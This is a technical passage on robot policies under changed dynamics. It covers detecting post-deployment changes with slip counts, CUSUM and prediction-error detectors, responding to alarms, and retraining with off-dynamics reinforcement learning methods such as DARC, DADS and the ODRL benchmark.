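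Predicting the path helped more than predicting the outlines of objects or a verbal description of the movement. On three of the four tasks, training with all three extra targets raised success by 5 percentage points when the model had data only from the target robot, and by 19 with the largest set of data from other robots. All the arms already used the same gripper commands, so these gains came on top of any benefit from a shared format. The models still did clearly worse with a gripper absent from pretraining than when they had pretrained on the target robot.

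For someone replacing an arm now, a designed command format is the better starting point, provided the new arm can carry out the old movements. The engineer can check this before running the policy by putting the old arm's recorded gripper paths through the new arm's inverse kinematics. The software counts the positions that are out of reach and the joint speeds and torques that exceed the motors' limits. The Qwen team used a version of the reach check when turning videos of human hands into robot demonstrations. They tried different positions for each robot's base to find where the arm could reach the most sampled poses. They also slowed the recordings by a factor of about 1.7 to 4, because people's hands had moved much faster than the robots in the team's data. If the new arm fails the check at every base position, even when the movements are slowed, it needs its own demonstrations or training.

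## Detecting a change after deployment and retraining

An engineer can check a new arm before switching it on, but some changes happen later. A motor wears out, someone swaps in heavier mugs, or water leaks onto the floor. Someone has to notice the change, decide what the robot should do in the meantime, and retrain the policy if necessary.

### Normal images in an abnormal order

A common safeguard is a monitor that compares each camera image with the training images and raises an alarm if it looks unusual. It can catch fog or a cracked lens, but it can miss the heavy mug, because every frame shows an ordinary mug at an ordinary height. Only the sequence is unusual, because a command that used to raise the mug by 10 millimetres now raises it by 8.

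*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls changes to the observations sensory anomalies and changes to the transition probabilities semantic anomalies. To detect a semantic anomaly, a monitor generally has to examine how one state follows another, and knowing which action was taken between them helps.

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) points out that detecting a change is fairly easy when neither the policy nor the environment is random. If an unchanged policy starts reaching new states, the dynamics have probably changed. At the ledge, however, one slip is weak evidence of a change because the robot occasionally slips on a dry floor too, so the monitor has to count slips.

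### A threshold, its false alarms and its delay

Suppose the robot spends most of its day on level ground, where a slip does no harm and the floor is the same as on the ledge. The robot slips on 1% of steps when the floor is dry and on 20% when it is wet. A simple monitor counts the slips in each block of 20 steps and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold. The table gives the average number of steps until an alarm. It includes a floor with a 4% slip rate, at which the detour is already better than the ledge.

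| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms, dry floor | Delay at 4% slips | Delay at 20% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 slip in a block | 110 | 36 | 20 |
| 2 slips in a block | 1,190 | 105 | 21 |
| 3 slips in a block | 20,000 | 460 | 25 |
| Running score above 5 | 2,000 | 140 | 12 |

The last rule is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard method in quality control. Each slip adds log(0.20/0.01) = 3.00 to the score and each clean step adds log(0.80/0.99) = −0.21, but the score never drops below zero. Two slips with no more than four clean steps between them are enough to trigger an alarm. This rule gives fewer false alarms than the two-slip rule and detects the wet floor sooner, partly because it can raise an alarm in the middle of a block. It is slower than the two-slip rule when the slip rate is 4%, because its scores assume a rate of 20%.

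None of these rules is fast enough for a robot already on the wet ledge, so the alarm has to come before the crossing.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Most robots have no single event, such as a slip, that engineers can count. Engineers can instead train a model on normal operation to predict the next state, then treat large prediction errors as evidence of a change. PEDM, a detector by Haider and colleagues, does this with an ensemble of networks that take the current state and action as input.

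Nasvytis and colleagues compared PEDM with their own detector, DEXTER. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks, from the last ten states and measures how easily they can be told apart from those of normal operation. It makes no predictions. The researchers fed each detector's scores into a CUSUM, set DEXTER's alarm threshold to produce false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, and built PEDM's alarm the same way.

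The next table covers CartPole, a pole-balancing task. AUROC is the probability that a random step after the change scores higher than a random step before it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An episode with no alarm counts as its full length, about 200 steps.

| Change | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled commands, minor | 0.59 | 0.76 | 153 | 45 |
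| Rescaled commands, severe | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2 | 50 |
| Body mass, minor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 | 46 |
| Body mass, severe | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3 | 51 |
| Outside force, minor | 0.59 | 0.72 | 127 | 48 |
| Outside force, severe | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1 | 200 |

PEDM detected severe changes almost at once but usually detected minor ones only late in the episode. DEXTER did better on minor changes, which may be hard to detect from one step but easier from ten. A detector with a high AUROC still needs the right threshold to give a useful alarm. On a simulated arm with severely rescaled commands, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 but took 197 steps on average to raise an alarm.

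PEDM was also poor at detecting when random disturbances became correlated over time without getting larger. When such disturbances affected CartPole's dynamics, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for DEXTER. On the simulated arm, DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.70.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's statistics with the average of the recent readings and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the others. Their detector trained in about two seconds instead of 20 minutes and scored 0.70 to 0.87 on the same arm test. PEDM still scored much higher on four of the arm's five severe changes, with 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and these results support that.

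Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, built another detector from models that predict the next state. When they changed physical parameters such as gravity or mass in four simulated tasks, it scored between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for PEDM. They describe its detection rate as guaranteed, but the guarantee increases false alarms. To catch 95% of changed transitions, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors on normal data, so a single model would also flag about 95% of normal transitions. To reduce these false alarms, they use five models and raise an alarm only when all five agree.

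A plain measure of prediction error may be enough to detect a change. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested monitors on short recordings of a pushing task, some of which had been disturbed. The root-mean-square prediction error scored 0.982, while a monitor that took the maximum of several measures scored 0.957. The disturbances were synthetic, so this is weaker evidence about real changes in physics.

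An agent with a world model can use that model's prediction error to detect a change. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, ran a CUSUM detector on the prediction error of DreamerV3 as it controlled a simulated walking robot. After gravity doubled, the detector raised an alarm within 200 to 1,000 frames in each of three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. It compares each error with the recent average so that the agent's own learning doesn't set it off. That comparison would probably also make it miss gradual changes, such as a motor wearing out slowly, which Yang leaves to future work.

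### Why the old policy's confidence is no guide

Other detectors monitor the agent's uncertainty about its own return. In *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) trained an agent on CartPole with a pole length of 0.5. For each action, the agent predicted ten quantiles of the return, and Stan measured the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The simulator had no randomness, so the spread should be small in familiar conditions. Stan tested eight other pole lengths and flagged a change if the average spread rose by more than 0.01.

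| Pole length | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.599 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 2.180 | 2.637 | 2.195 | 1.449 | 1.034 |

The rule flagged the six large changes but not the two small ones. The spread peaked at a pole length of 2 and then fell, so it doesn't measure the size of the change. The rule also flagged the shortest pole, which the agent still balanced for the full 500 steps. Stan used one trained agent and no noise, and a noisy system would need a different threshold.

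A spread detector can work only if the new dynamics lead the agent into situations where its predictions are uncertain. At the start of the ledge, the robot is in a familiar square and still predicts a return of 7.29 for going east, whether the ledge is wet or dry. More generally, Prashant and colleagues explain that an agent learns its confidence in the training environment, so it can remain confident about a transition that the new dynamics have made unlikely.

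In their results on a simulated four-legged robot, an uncertainty-based detector called UBOOD scored 0.877 at recognizing unfamiliar states but 0.376 at recognizing changed motor strength. A score below 0.5 means its uncertainty tended to be higher in normal episodes than in changed ones. This is a reason not to rely on the assumption in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) that a policy will be unsure wherever its world model makes large errors.

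### Faults that normal operation hides

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if normal operation does not reveal it, as when a robot always takes a detour and never touches a wet ledge. A motor may weaken unnoticed because the current task hardly uses it, even though the next task depends on it.

The proposed remedy is to make a few test movements with individual motors and compare each response with those predicted for a healthy motor and a faulty one. This detected the fault in 75% of trials on a simulated running robot, compared with 8.5% for randomly chosen tests. On a humanoid, it detected the fault in only 16.5%, so passing the tests doesn't prove that every motor is healthy.

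The system then decides whether to use the adjusted policy for each possible task. If μ is the predicted return and σ its standard deviation, it calculates a cautious lower limit,

L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α),

where α is the accepted chance that the true return is lower. It uses the policy only if L reaches a required minimum. With α = 10%, L is three standard deviations below the prediction. For example, if the robot values the ledge at 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, L is 5.5, which is less than the detour's 6, so it takes the detour. The limit depends on an accurate model of the fault. In Nguyen and Huynh's tests, the true return was below the limit in 15% of cases in one comparison, and in 27% when the faults had severities the detector was not calibrated for.

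### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how bad each mistake would be. Crossing a wet ledge is much worse than taking an unnecessary detour, so the robot should take the detour once the probability of a wet floor exceeds 13%. Suppose one block of steps in 100 comes from a wet floor, and the alarm goes off after at least two slips in a block. The probability of a wet floor after an alarm is then 36%, so the robot should take the detour, even though almost two-thirds of alarms are false. If the alarm instead goes off after at least one slip, the probability is only 5%, and the robot should carry on.

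Few robots have such a convenient detour. Slowing down can help if it leaves more time to correct errors, as when an arm lifts an unexpectedly heavy mug, but the policy must also work at the lower speed. The robot can also hand control to a person, if there is enough time for them to take over, or to a more cautious controller. Stan suggests a conservative policy trained under varied conditions.

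As a last resort, the agent can stop, but it has to do so safely. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a car that parks itself at the side of the road. A walking robot that cuts its motors in mid-step will fall, and a robot arm holding a mug should put it down before stopping. Engineers need to build and test these responses before deployment.

If the policy can update its beliefs during an episode, it may cope without further training. Otherwise, the engineer has to retrain it.

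### Practising in the old simulator with a corrected reward

After a change, an engineer usually has a little data from the new system and plenty from the old one, often with a simulator that can produce more. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning uses both sets of data. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, DARC. The agent keeps training in the old simulator but loses reward for transitions that are less likely on the new system than in the simulator.

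The correction comes from comparing two distributions over whole episodes. The desired one, p, favours episodes that are likely under the new dynamics and earn a high reward. The other, q, describes what the policy does in the old simulator. Leaving out the starting state, which has the same distribution in both,

p ∝ Π T_new(s′ | s, a) exp(r), and q = Π T_old(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

where each product runs over the steps of an episode. The method makes q as close to p as possible by minimizing the average of log q − log p over episodes in the old simulator. Substituting the two products and reversing the sign gives a quantity to maximize:

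E_old[Σ (r + log T_new − log T_old − log π)].

The term −log π rewards varied actions, and the two terms before it are the reward correction:

Δr = log [T_new(s′ | s, a) / T_old(s′ | s, a)].

The engineer doesn't know these probabilities, but two classifiers can estimate their ratio. The first looks at a state, an action and the next state, and estimates the odds that they came from the new system. By Bayes' rule, those odds are

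The odds that a transition (s, a, s′) came from the new dynamics rather than the old equal the ratio of the probabilities of reaching s′ under each, multiplied by the odds given s and a alone: P(new | s, a, s′) / P(old | s, a, s′) = [T_new / T_old] × [P(new | s, a) / P(old | s, a)].

The second classifier takes only the state and action as input and estimates the last factor. Subtracting its log-odds from the first classifier's gives Δr. Without the second classifier, the agent could lose reward simply because a state was more common in the old data.

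Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots with a disabled joint, and on a fourth task with a new obstacle. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly on the new system, and used a fifth to a tenth as much data from that system.

At the ledge, the correction has the right sign but is too small. If the old simulator has a dry floor and the real floor is wet, a clean step gets −0.21 and a slip gets +3.00. Slips are rare in the simulator, so the average is −0.18 per step. This lowers the value of the crossing from 7.29 to 6.58, which is still more than the detour's 6. If we ignore the bonus for varied actions, the robot would still learn to take the ledge. The correction reflects how much the probabilities differ, not how much that difference reduces the robot's return. Doubling the correction would make the detour the better choice here, but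 an engineer would have to know to double it.

### When the old simulator lacks the new transitions

DARC assumes full support, meaning that every transition possible on the new system is also possible in the old simulator. If T_old is zero for such a transition, Δr is infinite, but the agent never receives it because the simulator never produces that transition.

If the simulator has no slips, each clean step gets a correction of log 0.8 = −0.22, and the value of the crossing falls from 8 to 7.11, so the robot takes the ledge. It would take the ledge even if the penalty for a fall were 1,000 instead of 10, because it never falls in the simulator. With a 1% slip rate in the simulator, the larger penalty would lower the crossing's value to −32 even before the correction, and the robot would choose the detour.

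The old simulator can also lack useful transitions. With the robot's wires crossed, "south" moves it east, which never happens in the old simulator, so no reward correction can teach the robot to go east by choosing "south".

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the simulator so that it covers more transitions. They also found that the simulator does not always need to cover every transition possible on the new system. In the obstacle task, a robot could bounce off the obstacle only on the new system, yet DARC still worked, probably because the best policy was to run away from the obstacle.

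Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, study the case where some transitions are missing. Their bound on the difference in a policy's return has an extra term,

γ/(1 − γ) × E_new[Σ T_new(s′ | s, a) |V_old(s′)|],

where the sum covers only the next states that the old dynamics cannot produce. The term is large when those states are likely and their values are far from zero.

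Their method, DADS, picks old transitions more often if they are likely on the new system. It then blends them with new ones,

x = λx_old + (1 − λ)x_new,

and applies a reward correction like DARC's. Blending can create impossible events, such as a robot that hangs halfway between the ledge and the bottom of the pit. DADS limits this by mostly drawing values of λ close to 0 or 1, which keeps most blends near a real transition. It still needs some new data that contains the missing transitions.

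### What the ODRL benchmark found

Researchers used to test these methods on tasks of their own design, which made the results hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, built a shared benchmark. Its walking and running robots face four kinds of change:

| Change | How the new system differs |
|---|---|
| Friction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the old value |
| Gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the old value |
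| Kinematics | Some joints can turn less far |
| Morphology | Some limbs or the torso have a different size |

The benchmark also has mazes with new layouts and a robot hand with restricted joints or shorter fingers. The list of states and commands never changes, so the benchmark doesn't cover an arm with an extra joint. In the main comparison, each method got one million steps on the old system and 100,000 on the new one.

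No method was best on every task. PAR, which lowers the reward for old transitions that fit the new dynamics badly, did best with the walking and running robots but failed with the hand, where only DARC and one other method did fairly well. No method achieved a meaningful score in the mazes. A standard algorithm trained on old and new data together often did well. Training on the old system and then fine-tuning on the new one often gave poor results when gravity or body shape had changed.

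Some newer work models the new system directly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MOBODY* that reward penalties keep the agent where the two systems behave alike, so it may never find a good strategy elsewhere. Their model shares most of its parts between the systems but has a separate part for interpreting actions in each, because reaching the same next state may take different commands. In principle, this could handle crossed wires. They report average improvements over earlier methods of 44% for changes in gravity and friction and 25% for changes in kinematics and morphology, using 200 times as much data from the old system as from the new one. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses ODRL's gravity and friction tests.

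### Keeping or discarding old data

Old data can also hinder an agent. Yang compared three responses to a sudden change in the simulated walking robot: continuing to train on all the data, resetting the part of the world model that predicts dynamics, and keeping only the latest 10,000 transitions. Each response began exactly when the change did. The table shows average returns over three runs.

| Change and period | Keep everything | Reset the model | Discard old data |
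|---|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Double gravity, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Half motor strength, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Half motor strength, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

At first, discarding old data worked better than resetting the model, but later the two worked about equally well. Yang attributes this to the encoder still being useful, since the change affected how states evolve but not how observations relate to states. After a milder change, to 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that kept everything recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded old data reached about 716.

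This helps to explain why mixing old and new data often worked in ODRL, though the two studies also used different algorithms. Old data is useful while it is still roughly accurate. An engineer who can't tell how severe a change is can train one policy with the old data and one without, then compare them on the new system. Scores in the old simulator are a poor substitute for this comparison, because Lyu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between returns on the old and new systems. The detector also needs retraining, or it will keep raising alarms about dynamics that are now normal.
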